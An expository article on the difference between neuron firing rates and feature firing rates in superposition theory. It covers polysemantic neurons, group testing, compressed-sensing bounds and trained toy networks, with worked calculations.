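# Neuron Activation Sparsity and Feature Sparsity in Superposition Theory

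## Neurons, features and the two meanings of sparsity

Sparsity has two meanings in the study of neural networks. Activation sparsity is high when most of a network's hidden units are inactive on most inputs. Feature sparsity is high when each feature occurs in few inputs. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". The two kinds of sparsity can differ because one hidden unit often responds to several unrelated features. Such a unit is active more often than any one of its features occurs, and it can be inactive on nearly every input and still have no single meaning.

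Kenyon cells, the principal neurons of the insect mushroom body, are a parallel case in biology. They receive odor signals and fire sparsely. *An Efficient Coding Hypothesis Links Sparsity and Selectivity of Neural Responses* (Blättler and Hahnloser, 2011) attributes this sparseness to synchronized excitation from densely firing neurons, together with broad inhibition that effectively gives the Kenyon cells a high firing threshold.

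### The hidden layer

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers move information between tokens. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process each token separately, and they hold about two-thirds of the parameters in the models examined in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023).

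Leaving out some normalization, an MLP layer takes the vector x and computes

z = W_in x + b_in  
a = ReLU(z)  
output = W_out a + b_out

where the W's are matrices of learned weights, the b's are learned offsets (biases), and ReLU, the rectified linear unit, replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest alone. A neuron, in the sense used from here on, is one coordinate of a. Its input weights and bias determine which inputs push it above zero. When it is above zero, the layer adds the neuron's own vector of output weights to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's value. When it is at zero it contributes nothing.

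The Pythia models that Gurnee and colleagues studied use GELU instead of ReLU. GELU is a similar but smooth function whose output dips slightly below zero and is seldom exactly zero, so researchers must pick a threshold before they can call a neuron active.

### Features as directions

The usual picture of how a network represents features comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Each feature has a direction in activation space, and the activation vector is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. The classic evidence comes from word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as if gender were a direction that could be added or removed. Only the step from features to activations has to be linear. A feature can still be a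 complicated function of the input, as whether a text is in French is a complicated function of its letters.

The definition of a feature is less settled. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions and lean towards the third, a property that a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. Gurnee and colleagues settle for a property that most humans would recognize. The choice affects any measurement of how rare features are, since "French" is far more common than "French noun", and the network might represent either.

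In a purely linear layer, nothing favors aligning features with neurons, because one could rotate the activations, undo the rotation in the next layer's weights, and have the same network with different coordinates. The activation function removes this freedom because it acts on each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU turns z = (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we first rotate z by 45 degrees to get (√2, 0), ReLU changes nothing, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The hidden layer's coordinates are therefore special, which is called having a privileged basis. This favors aligning features with neurons but does not guarantee it. The residual stream has no activation function of its own and no privileged basis, which is why Elhage and colleagues generally reserve the word "neuron" for places like the MLP hidden layer.

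### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of almost orthogonal directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not orthogonal. This causes interference, because a feature that is present makes every feature whose direction overlaps with its own appear faintly present too.

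Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, two features in a single dimension. The first feature adds 1 to the stored number when it is present, and the second subtracts 1. A stored value of 1 therefore means that the first feature is present, and −1 means that the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel to 0, which is also the stored value when neither is present. If each feature independently appears on 1 percent of inputs, both appear together on one input in 10,000.

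A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Two counts describe this sharing more exactly. Features per neuron, r, is the number of features that drive one neuron, and neurons per feature, s, is the number of neurons that one feature drives. One small network that Elhage and colleagues trained has ten features and five neurons. When the features are rare enough, each comes to correspond to a different pair of neurons, which together identify the feature though neither does alone. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, and each neuron belongs to four of them, so s is 2 and r is 4.

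Gurnee and colleagues found something similar in a real language model. Three neurons in one early layer of a Pythia model all fire on the phrase "social security", and each also fires on many other things. The sum of their activations separates that phrase almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens the researchers observed.

### Firing rates

The feature firing rate, p, is the share of inputs on which a given feature is present. Elhage and colleagues write S for the probability that a feature is absent, so p = 1 − S. The neuron firing rate, q, is the share of inputs on which a given neuron is active above a stated threshold. Researchers can measure p from the data if they know the network's features. Nobody has a list of the features in a trained language model, so researchers can directly measure only q there.

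The definition of q has to include the threshold, because a firing rate is hard to interpret without it. In Blättler and Hahnloser's model of birdsong processing, about half the neurons were active at any time when the threshold was zero. Raising the threshold without changing the trained weights reduced the share to 20 percent, then to 1 or 2 percent, then to 0.4 percent. The inputs also affect q, since a neuron that detects French has a high q on French text and a low q on computer code.

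### Population and lifetime sparseness

Neuroscientists distinguish population sparseness, where few units in a population are active on any one input, from lifetime sparseness, where one unit is active on few of the inputs it receives. An invented example with five neurons and six inputs, where 1 means active and 0 means silent, shows how the two relate.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Share of neurons active |
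|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/5 |
| Input 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/5 |
| Input 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/5 |
| Input 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/5 |
| Input 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2/5 |
| Input 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/5 |
| Share of inputs (q) | 6/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0/6 | 10/30 |

Each row shows population activity, and each column shows lifetime activity. The share of active entries averages one third across the rows and one third across the columns. Foldiak and Endres (2008) point out in *Sparse coding* that these two averages must be equal, because both are the number of active entries divided by the total number of entries, here 10 out of 30.

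The equal averages show very little about the individual neurons. Neuron A fires on every input, while neuron E fires on none. Spreading the same ten firings evenly, two per neuron, would leave the average unchanged. So would having all five neurons fire together on inputs 1 and 2 and stay silent on the other four. Each neuron would then be fairly selective, active on a third of its inputs, but on any given input either all the neurons would be active or none would.

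The equality also fails when an average leaves out entries. If the column average excludes the silent neuron E, lifetime activity rises from 33 to 42 percent while the rows stay the same. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) plotted average firing frequency for OPT, a family of language models with ReLU neurons, but included only neurons that fired at least once. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70 percent of neurons never fired over about 20 million tokens. For such a layer, the share of all neurons active on a typical token is less than a third of the plotted average.

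Graded measures break the equality in another way. Studies of smell often use an index that takes the strength of each response into account, as *Target-dependent routing of sensory information in the olfactory system* does for cells and odors. In its usual form, for n responses r₁ to rₙ, it is

S = [1 − (Σrᵢ)² / (n Σrᵢ²)] / (1 − 1/n)

This S, which is unrelated to the S of Elhage and colleagues, is 0 when all responses are equal and 1 when only one is nonzero. Computing it over the odors for one cell gives lifetime sparseness, and computing it over the cells for one odor gives population sparseness. In the table above, population sparseness averages 0.83 over the inputs. Lifetime sparseness averages 0.70 over the neurons, excluding neuron E, for which the formula is zero divided by zero.

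### Rare or frequent, one meaning or many

How often a neuron fires and how many features it responds to are separate questions, and all four combinations of answers are possible.

When most people hope that sparse networks will be easy to read, they are thinking of monosemantic neurons that rarely fire. Voita and colleagues found one in the largest OPT model that fires on "weather", with or without a capital or a leading space, and on almost nothing else. They counted a neuron as a detector of certain tokens only if it fired at least 95 percent of the times those tokens appeared, and those tokens accounted for at least 95 percent of its firing.

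The ten-feature network of Elhage and colleagues has a polysemantic neuron that rarely fires. If each feature is present on 1 percent of inputs, a neuron that responds to four of them can be active on at most 4 percent of inputs. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron in the smallest Pythia model that fires on "prime factors" and many unrelated phrases. Each phrase is rare, but how often the neuron fires depends on how many phrases it responds to.

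A neuron can fire often and still have a single meaning if its feature is common. A neuron for "this text is English" would be an example. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes a way to look for such neurons, which computes q separately for each language as the share of that language's tokens on which the neuron is above zero. An ideal English neuron would score 1 on English and 0 on every other language. On a collection that is 70 percent English, it would fire on 70 percent of tokens and still have a single meaning, just as the "weather" neuron does. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron close to this ideal for French. Setting it to zero in a small model raised the prediction error on French text by 8 percent and barely changed the error on other text. They are still cautious about calling it monosemantic, because it also fires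 on French names in non-French text, and ruling out some very rare second feature would mean searching billions of tokens.

The evidence for neurons that are both frequent and polysemantic is less direct. Voita and colleagues found almost no dead neurons in the upper half of the OPT models, and the neurons there fire more often than those in lower layers. They suggest that the upper layers handle fine-grained meanings that far outnumber the available neurons, so few neurons can be dedicated to a single concept. Many would then fire often and be polysemantic. This is a reasonable guess, but it rests on firing rates, which would look the same if each of those neurons tracked one common feature.

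### The gap between neurons and features

Elhage and colleagues write that neurons are less sparse than the features they represent, and that superposition takes advantage of this "gap". An ordinary, dense network does the same amount of computation for a neuron whether its output is zero or not. Language models store facts about people of modest fame, each of whom probably appears in fewer than one token in a million. A neuron dedicated to one such person would be inactive almost all the time. If it also represents other rare features, and these features seldom occur together, the network gains capacity with little interference.

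The sentence comes from a discussion of mixture-of-experts models, which divide their neurons into blocks called experts and run only a few blocks on each input. In the extreme case, a network would spend compute only on neurons that fire. One could then split a polysemantic neuron into several dedicated ones without using more compute, because together they would fire about as much as the original, and features would no longer have a reason to share a neuron. Elhage and colleagues therefore expected less superposition in mixture-of-experts models. They mention preliminary comparisons that pointed the same way but, as Shi and colleagues note, published neither the method nor the numbers.

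Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested the idea on toy networks. They compared a dense network of 20 dimensions and 100 features with versions that split the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The more experts a network had, the fewer features it represented per dimension. The dense network had the most superposition and reconstructed its inputs best. This supports the prediction, at least in toy networks. The experiment does not measure the gap between neuron and feature firing rates, because the hidden layers have no activation function and so no neurons with firing rates to compare.

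### Polysemanticity without superposition

Polysemanticity is the observation that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. Superposition is one explanation for it, and a good one, since a layer that responds to more features than it has neurons must have some neurons that respond to more than one feature.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues start with two features and two neurons, one feature per neuron, and rotate the arrangement by 45 degrees. The neurons then carry (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and (f₁ + f₂)/√2, where f₁ and f₂ are the strengths of the two features. Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the features are not in superposition, because there are only two of them in two dimensions, their directions are still at right angles, and rotating back recovers each one exactly.

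A ReLU would spoil this by cutting off the first neuron's negative values, unless the neuron had a positive bias large enough to keep it above zero. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks learned such biases when the design allowed it. Such a neuron is active on every input, so its firing rate carries no information about either feature.

Papers do not always distinguish polysemanticity from superposition. Chaudhari and colleagues, for instance, use "more monosemantic" as shorthand for "less superposition", whether or not the features line up with neurons. Neurons can also become polysemantic for other reasons, including accidents of training in networks with spare capacity. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has yet measured how much each cause contributes to the polysemantic neurons of a trained model.

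## How often a neuron fires when it serves many rare features

Under a few simplifying assumptions, we can calculate how much more often a polysemantic neuron fires than any one of its features occurs. We find that the neuron can fire on almost every input even when each of its features is rare.

Suppose that each feature is either present or absent, that each is present with probability p, and that features occur independently of one another. Suppose also that a neuron has positive weights from r features, no connection to the rest, and a threshold so low that any one of the r features makes it fire. The neuron is then silent only when all r features are absent. Each is absent with probability 1 − p, and because they are independent, the probabilities multiply:

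share of inputs on which the neuron is silent = (1 − p)^r  
q = 1 − (1 − p)^r

When rp is much smaller than 1, q is approximately rp, the average number of the neuron's features present on an input. This slightly overstates q because it counts an input twice if two of the features are present. The approximation fails when rp is large, since rp can exceed 1, the maximum value of q. If the features have different firing rates p₁ to pᵣ, the exact formula becomes q = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pᵣ).

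For a whole layer, r follows from counting connections. If F features each drive s neurons, there are Fs connections. Dividing them among N neurons gives an average of

r = Fs/N

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) measured both quantities in a network trained to imitate another with eight times as many neurons, and found r to be about 150, while this formula gives 160.

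Statisticians have studied the same model, called group testing, since 1943. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019) traces it to a proposal to screen US army recruits for syphilis by mixing blood samples from many men and testing the mixture. The test is positive if at least one man in the pool is infected. A feature corresponds to a recruit and a neuron to a pooled test, so results about finding the infected men also apply to finding the features that are present.

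### A worked example

If a layer has N = 1,000 neurons and F = 10,000 features, and each feature is present on 0.1 percent of inputs, then an input contains 10 features on average.

| Neurons per feature (s) | Features per neuron (r) | Neuron firing rate (q) | Neurons active on an average input | Chance that a given one of its features is present when a neuron fires (p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.0% | 10 | 10% |
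| 5 | 50 | 4.9% | 49 | 2% |
| 500 | 5,000 | 99.3% | 993 | 0.1% |

The features are equally rare in all three rows, which differ only in how many neurons each feature drives. This difference alone takes the neurons from firing on 1 input in 100 to firing on more than 99 in 100. In the last row, an average of five of a neuron's features are present per input, so the neuron's firing is almost no evidence that any particular one of them is present.

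### Why a firing rate does not show how many features a neuron serves

If every feature had the same known firing rate, one could solve the formula for r:

r = ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p)

With q = 4.9 percent and p = 0.1 percent, this gives r = 50. But researchers studying a trained network do not know p, and many combinations of p and r produce the same q. A neuron that fires on 4.9 percent of inputs may serve one feature that occurs on 4.9 percent of inputs, ten features at 0.5 percent each, or fifty at 0.1 percent each. It may also serve one feature at 4 percent and nine at 0.1 percent each, in which case one feature accounts for most of its firing.

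The neuron fires whenever any of its features is present, so none of them can be more common than its firing rate, q. A neuron that rarely fires therefore serves only rare features, but it may serve any number of them.

To separate these cases, researchers have to look at the inputs that make the neuron fire. They can draw a random sample of those inputs, look for a shared property, and then check how often the neuron fires on inputs with that property and how often the inputs on which it fires have it. If the neuron serves a single feature, both rates are close to 100 percent. If it serves fifty equally common features, it still fires whenever any one of them is present, but each accounts for only about 2 percent of its firing. Voita and colleagues tested their token detectors in both directions for this reason. The sample also has to be large, because a random sample of 100 inputs on which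 the fifty-feature neuron fires would be expected to miss six or seven of the features.

Which other neurons fire alongside a neuron is also evidence of how many features it serves, and using this evidence requires no guesses about what the features are. If each feature activates five neurons (s = 5), a neuron that serves one feature always fires with the same four others, while a neuron that serves fifty features fires with up to fifty different groups of four. Other features also activate about 45 unrelated neurons on a typical input, so researchers would need many inputs to pick out the recurring groups.

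Recordings from the human brain raise the same difficulty. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* reports that neurons in that region respond on average to 1 to 3 percent of the pictures shown. One neuron produced 45 percent of its spikes in response to a picture of Stonehenge and the rest in response to 11 other pictures or between trials. The researchers could not have found this preference from a low response rate alone; they had to sort the spikes by picture. Even with the spikes sorted, the number of features a neuron serves may be debatable. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, mention a neuron that responded to pictures of both Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow, who starred together in *Friends*. One could describe it as serving two features, one for each actress, or a single feature for the series.

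### How combinations of neurons identify features

When s = 1, the ten features that share a neuron all make only that neuron fire, so no later computation can recover which of the ten was present. A typical input activates ten neurons with ten candidates each, which leaves about 10¹⁰ possible combinations of features. Giving the features different weights would help only if features always had the same strength, because otherwise a weak feature with a large weight would look like a strong feature with a small one.

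When s = 5, each of the 10,000 features can have its own combination of neurons, because there are about 8 trillion ways to choose five neurons from 1,000. Two features may share one or two neurons and still differ in the others.

Group testing provides a simple way to read such a code. In the example, if a neuron doesn't fire, all fifty of its features are absent. The COMP algorithm, described in *The capacity of Bernoulli nonadaptive group testing* (2015), rules out every item that appears in a negative test and marks all the others as present. Its only errors are absent features marked as present.

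False alarms are uncommon in the example. If the wiring is random, an absent feature causes a false alarm only when other features activate all five of its neurons. Other features activate each of these neurons on about 4.8 percent of inputs. If the five were independent, all of them would be active together about once in 4 million inputs. Some of them share other features, which roughly doubles the chance. With nearly 10,000 absent features to rule out, COMP gives a false alarm on about one input in 200 and identifies the full set of active features on the rest.

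At s = 500, features again have different combinations of neurons, but too many neurons are active to tell which features are present. If exactly ten features are present, each neuron has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being silent, so about one neuron in the layer is silent. Its silence rules out 5,000 features and leaves 5,000 as candidates.

Aldridge and colleagues describe this trade-off in terms of information. A yes-or-no result carries one bit when both answers are equally likely and less otherwise. In the example, specifying which features are present takes about 114 bits on average. The on-off states of the 1,000 neurons can carry at most about 80 bits when s = 1, 281 when s = 5 and 58 when s = 500, so of these three values only s = 5 gives enough capacity.

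Capacity is greatest when s is about 69. Each neuron then serves 690 features and fires on half of all inputs. This agrees with the group-testing designs that Aldridge and colleagues recommend, in which the number of tests per item is proportional to the number of tests divided by the number of infected items. So the most compact code for very rare features uses neurons that are not sparse. Rare features do not by themselves require sparse neurons, though sparse neurons may have other advantages, such as being easier to read.

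### The compressed-sensing bound

Compressed sensing is the mathematical study of how to recover a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a much smaller number of weighted sums. Aldridge and colleagues call group testing its "Boolean counterpart", because a pooled test reports only yes or no where compressed sensing uses the sum itself. For a network, the list contains the strengths of all n features, of which at most k are present at once, and the weighted sums are the m coordinates of an activation vector. The central condition is

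m = Ω(k log(n/k))

In words, the number of dimensions must be at least a constant times the number of features present at once, multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of total features to features present. The symbol Ω means "at least a constant times", and the constant depends on how much error is acceptable. For k = 10 and n = 10,000, with logarithms to base 2 and a constant of 1, the bound is about 100. The formula's form reflects the number of possible sets of features. There are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose ten features from 10,000, and telling them apart takes at least 111 yes-or-no answers.

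*Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* (Do Ba, Indyk and colleagues, 2011) proves that no method can improve on this condition by more than a constant factor if recovery has to tolerate small disturbances in the features. Its simpler proof starts with a large collection of feature lists that differ from one another in many places, and surrounds each with a ball of slightly disturbed versions. If m is too small, the images of these balls cannot all fit in the m-dimensional space without overlapping. Where two images overlap, an activation vector has two very different explanations, and any decoder must get at least one wrong. Because the limit concerns information, it applies even to a decoder with unlimited computing power, as *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) points out. The logarithm is necessary because recovery must tolerate every small disturbance. The 2011 paper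 also shows that when the disturbance is random and spread evenly over the features, a number of dimensions proportional to k is enough.

The condition seems to allow exponentially many features, since n appears only inside a logarithm. But that assumes that k stays fixed as n grows. Elhage and colleagues point out that if each feature keeps the same firing rate p, adding features also adds to the number present at once, which is about np. The condition becomes

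m = Ω(n p log(1/p))

and the greatest possible number of features is then proportional to m. With the same base and constant as before, the limit is about 15 features per dimension when p is 1 percent and about 100 when p is 0.1 percent. The layer in the example, with ten features per neuron, is well within it.

### Why a single layer recovers less

The positive results in compressed sensing rely on decoders that are more powerful than a network layer. One standard method, basis pursuit, chooses the feature list with the smallest total strength among all those that would produce the observed activations. It considers the features jointly, so evidence already explained by one feature does not also count in favor of another. A single layer computes each output separately, from one weighted sum.

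*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) calculates how many dimensions are needed for one fixed set of weighted sums to recover every feature in every possible combination of k features out of n. A number proportional to k² log n is enough, and at least a constant times (k²/log k) log(n/k) is necessary. The number needed grows almost as fast as the square of k, whereas in ordinary compressed sensing it grows in proportion to k.

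The square comes from interference. In the worst case, the interference from all k features adds up with the same sign, so each overlap between directions has to be smaller than the permitted error divided by k. Overlaps between random directions in m dimensions are typically about 1/√m, so making them k times smaller takes k² times as many dimensions. Garg and colleagues prove that choosing the directions more carefully cannot avoid this growth. Adding a bias and a ReLU does not help either, because both preserve the order of the weighted sums. If the sums for "present" and "absent" overlap, the outputs do too.

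This result covers every combination of features, including very unlucky ones. On a typical input, positive and negative interference partly cancel, so the total grows roughly with the square root of k. Vompa (2026) proves in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* that a number of dimensions proportional to k log n is enough for a linear readout to succeed with high probability on a given combination of features. Vompa also describes a decoder that refines its estimate in several steps and recovers more than a linear readout can.

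Ivanitskiy and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for features that are present independently with probability p, as in the example. They analyze the readout of the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where x lists the features present, the columns of W are their directions and b is a bias. A slightly negative bias pushes small interference below zero, where ReLU removes it, while the features that are present stay above zero. With suitable directions, this identifies the right features with high probability when up to about m/log n of them are present on average. To guarantee the right answer for every combination of features, the number present must stay below about √m. For 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 features, these limits are about 109 and 32, leaving out constants. A single layer can therefore come much closer to the compressed-sensing bound on typical inputs than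 in the worst case, at least for features that are either on or off.

The mathematical results assume well-chosen directions, but a trained network has to learn its directions and, as Elhage and colleagues note, often ignores some features to represent more important ones accurately. The size of the next layer is another limit. Garg and colleagues observe that each neuron computes only one weighted sum, so a layer of 1,000 neurons cannot give each of 10,000 features its own output, even if every feature is readable.

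A network also has to compute new features, which takes more neurons than representing them. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that for a broad class of tasks, such as finding which pairs of features are both present, a network with N neurons can compute at most on the order of N²/log N features. This is far fewer than the number it can represent, which is exponential in N.

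### Correlated features, negative weights and higher thresholds

The formula for q assumes independent features. If features are correlated, q can range from p, when all r features always occur together, to rp, when no two ever do (as long as rp is at most 1). For fifty features that each occur on 0.1 percent of inputs, the range is 0.1 to 5 percent. Independent features give 4.9 percent, near the top, because rare independent features seldom coincide. If the fifty formed ten independent groups of five, and the features in each group always occurred together, the neuron would fire on only 1 percent of inputs. Anyone who assumed that all the features were independent would estimate that it served ten.

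Correlation between features also affects how many neurons they can share. Features that never occur together can overlap heavily without interfering. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a brain area that represents reaching movements toward separate targets, only one of which the hand can reach at a time. In the worked example, the features can't be read at s = 500 because ten are usually present at once. If exactly one were present on every input, each neuron would fire half the time, and the pattern of active neurons would identify the feature. Choosing directions is harder for features that often occur together. According to Shi and colleagues, they may need separate directions, though in some toy models similar directions help the network reconstruct both.

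Negative weights lower the firing rate. Suppose half of a neuron's features push it up and half push it down by the same amount, and it fires when the total is above zero. With 25 features of each kind, each present 0.1 percent of the time, q falls from 4.9 to 2.4 percent, and with 2,500 of each kind it falls from 99.3 to about 41 percent. The neuron still depends on the same number of features, but half of them can only silence it, and researchers who look only at the inputs that make it fire will miss these. COMP also stops working, because a feature may be present but canceled by another, so a silent neuron no longer rules out any of its features.

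Negative weights can also make features easier to read. Shi and colleagues describe three features whose directions point to the corners of an equilateral triangle in a plane. When only one is present, the readouts for the other two are negative, and ReLU sets them to zero, so recovery is exact. When all three are present at equal strength, they cancel, and no decoder can tell this from an input with no features.

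A higher threshold can make the neuron fire less often in two ways. If features vary in strength, their weak occurrences no longer activate the neuron. If only half of each feature's occurrences are strong enough, the formula applies with p/2 in place of p, and the neuron with fifty features fires on 2.5 percent of inputs. If the threshold is higher than any single feature can reach, the neuron fires only when several features are present together, as with Kenyon cells that need several inputs at once. When rp is small, requiring two features reduces q from about rp to about (rp)²/2. For the neuron with fifty features, q falls from 4.9 to 0.12 percent.

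Requiring several features to be present before a neuron fires has the largest effect on neurons that serve many features. If a neuron serves 5,000 features, each present on 0.1 percent of inputs, it fires on 99.3 percent of inputs when one feature is enough but on only 3.2 percent when ten are required. It is then more selective than a neuron that serves fifty such features and requires only one. Yet when it does fire, the chance that a given feature is present is only 0.2 percent, about twice the rate across all inputs.

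## Why rarer features lead trained toy networks to share neurons

The formula for a neuron's firing rate takes the number of features per neuron, r, as given, but in a trained network r is a result of training. Features are more likely to share a neuron when they are rare, because rare features seldom occur together. If two independent features are each present with probability p, both are present with probability p².

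### Two features in one dimension

The simplest case has two equally important features and one linear hidden dimension. As in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, suppose each feature is independently present with probability p and, when present, has a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The network has to reproduce both strengths, x₁ and x₂, from a single stored number. Its loss is the sum of the two squared errors.

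One option is to store x₁ and drop x₂. The first output is then exact, and the best constant guess for the second is its mean, so the expected loss is the variance of x₂:

mean of x₂ = p ∫₀¹ x dx = p/2  
mean of x₂² = p ∫₀¹ x² dx = p/3  
loss = p/3 − (p/2)² = p/3 − p²/4

The other option is to share the dimension by storing h = x₁ − x₂ and reading the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only one feature is present, both outputs are exact. If both are present and x₂ is the smaller, the outputs are x₁ − x₂ and 0, and each falls short by x₂. The loss is therefore twice the square of the smaller strength. The smaller of two uniform numbers has density 2(1 − t), which gives

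loss = p² · 2 ∫₀¹ t² · 2(1 − t) dt = p² · 4(1/3 − 1/4) = p²/3

Sharing wins when p²/3 is less than p/3 − p²/4, which means when p is below 4/7.

| p | Loss from sharing | Loss from dropping one feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.0308 |
| 0.01 | 0.000033 | 0.0033 |

Between the last two rows, the cost of dropping a feature falls about tenfold and the cost of sharing falls a hundredfold.

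The threshold depends on the second feature's importance, the distribution of feature strengths, and what the network outputs for a dropped feature. Elhage and colleagues also varied the second feature's importance, which is the factor by which its squared error counts in the loss. If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has a smaller importance I, the same integrals give a lower loss for sharing when p is below 4I/(2 + 5I). For I = 0.1, the threshold is 0.16. For features that are simply on or off, Shi and colleagues calculate a loss of 2p² for sharing and p for dropping one feature, so the threshold is 1/2. They assume that the network outputs zero for the dropped feature. If it outputs the mean instead, the loss from dropping the feature is p − p² and the threshold falls to 1/3.

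Sharing a neuron lowers the loss only because of the ReLU. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear prediction of either feature from h leaves half of that feature's variance unexplained. The combined loss for the two features exactly equals the loss from dropping one of them, so a linear network gains nothing from sharing, however rare the features are.

The original analysis compared only a few hand-picked solutions. In a comment published with it, Tom McGrath calculated the expected loss exactly for networks without biases and found what he called a "confused feature" solution. Shi and colleagues report that it appears when features are common and both matter. Each feature gets a weight of about 1/√2, so both outputs equal the average of x₁ and x₂. The expected loss is half the mean of (x₁ − x₂)², which is again p/3 − p²/4. Without a bias, the network cannot output the mean of a dropped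 feature, so dropping one gives an expected loss of p/3, which is always worse than averaging. The correction changes the best solution for common features but not for rare ones, because weights of opposite sign still give a lower loss when p is below 4/7.

### More features than dimensions

For larger networks, Elhage and colleagues split the loss by how many features an input contains. As p shrinks, the terms for inputs with at most one feature dominate. On these inputs, negative overlaps between directions add nothing to the loss, because the ReLU removes them. They trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. Over a wide range of p, these networks used about half a dimension per feature and arranged the features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, as in the two-feature case. An m-dimensional space can hold at most 2m directions with no positive overlaps,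 which may be why this arrangement persists over that range.

Rarer features lead a network to share neurons only when it has fewer dimensions than features. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), toy networks with as many dimensions as features showed no superposition at any of the seven values of p tested. With twice as many features as dimensions, 74 percent of the features were in superposition at p = 0.7. With four or eight times as many, the transition to superposition came near p = 0.4.

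### Sharing in a layer of neurons

The networks so far have a linear hidden layer and so no neurons. To see how features map onto neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer:

h = ReLU(Wx)  
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

They gave this network ten features and five neurons, with each feature three quarters as important as the one before. For each value of p they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest loss.

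| p (approximate) | Neurons with one feature | Sharing among the other neurons | Features represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and above | 5 | none | 5 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 3 features in 2 neurons | 6 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 5 features in 3 neurons | 7 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 6 features in 4 neurons | 7 |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | 8 features in 5 neurons | 8 |
| 0.04 and below | 0 | 10 features in 5 neurons | 10 |

When features are common, the network represents only the five most important, each with its own neuron. As features become rarer, it represents more of them, and the least important ones share neurons first.

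The shared neurons work as a code in which each feature activates a different combination of neurons. In the second row, three features have input weights of roughly (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) on two neurons. The ReLU removes the negative values, so the first feature activates both neurons and the others activate one each. At p between 0.05 and 0.08, one neuron separates important features from unimportant ones. Important features activate three of the other four neurons and unimportant features activate one, or the reverse. There are four ways to choose three of those neurons and four ways to choose one, which is enough for eight features. When p is 0.04 or less, each of the ten features has a different pair of neurons.

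This network only has to reproduce its input, so the hidden ReLU isn't useful. Training bypasses it whenever possible, usually with positive hidden biases. Networks without hidden biases but with enough features imitate a bias by averaging over many features. Elhage and colleagues kept the network small partly to avoid this.

### Computing with shared neurons

Their next network needs its ReLU because it has to output the absolute value of each feature's strength, which is between −1 and 1 when the feature is present. Two neurons are enough for one feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and a network with three features and six neurons learned exactly this solution. The main experiment had 100 features and only 40 neurons, enough for 20 features without sharing. Each feature was 80 percent as important as the one before.

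At p = 1 and p = 0.3, every neuron represented a single feature. At p = 0.1, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic. At p = 0.03, a few were highly polysemantic and represented low-importance features. There were more of these neurons at p = 0.01, and they represented still more features at p = 0.003. At p = 0.001, every neuron was highly polysemantic.

Sharing starts at a much lower p in this 100-feature network than in the ten-feature one, likely in part because there is less to gain from it. The five features without a neuron at high p in the smaller network account for 19 percent of the total importance, compared with about 1 percent for the 80 features after the first 20 in the larger network.

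Elhage and colleagues worked out how some of the shared neurons compute. One such neuron has input weights of 2 from feature A and −1/2 from feature B, and output weights of 1/2 to A and 2 to B. When A is positive, A's output is correct, because 2 × 1/2 = 1, but B's output receives four times A's strength. When B is negative, B's output is also correct, and A's output receives only a quarter of B's strength, so nearly all the interference falls on B's output. When A is positive, a second neuron inhibits B's output strongly enough to push it below zero, and the output ReLU sets it to zero. The network still misses B when both features are active, but this seldom happens when features are rare.

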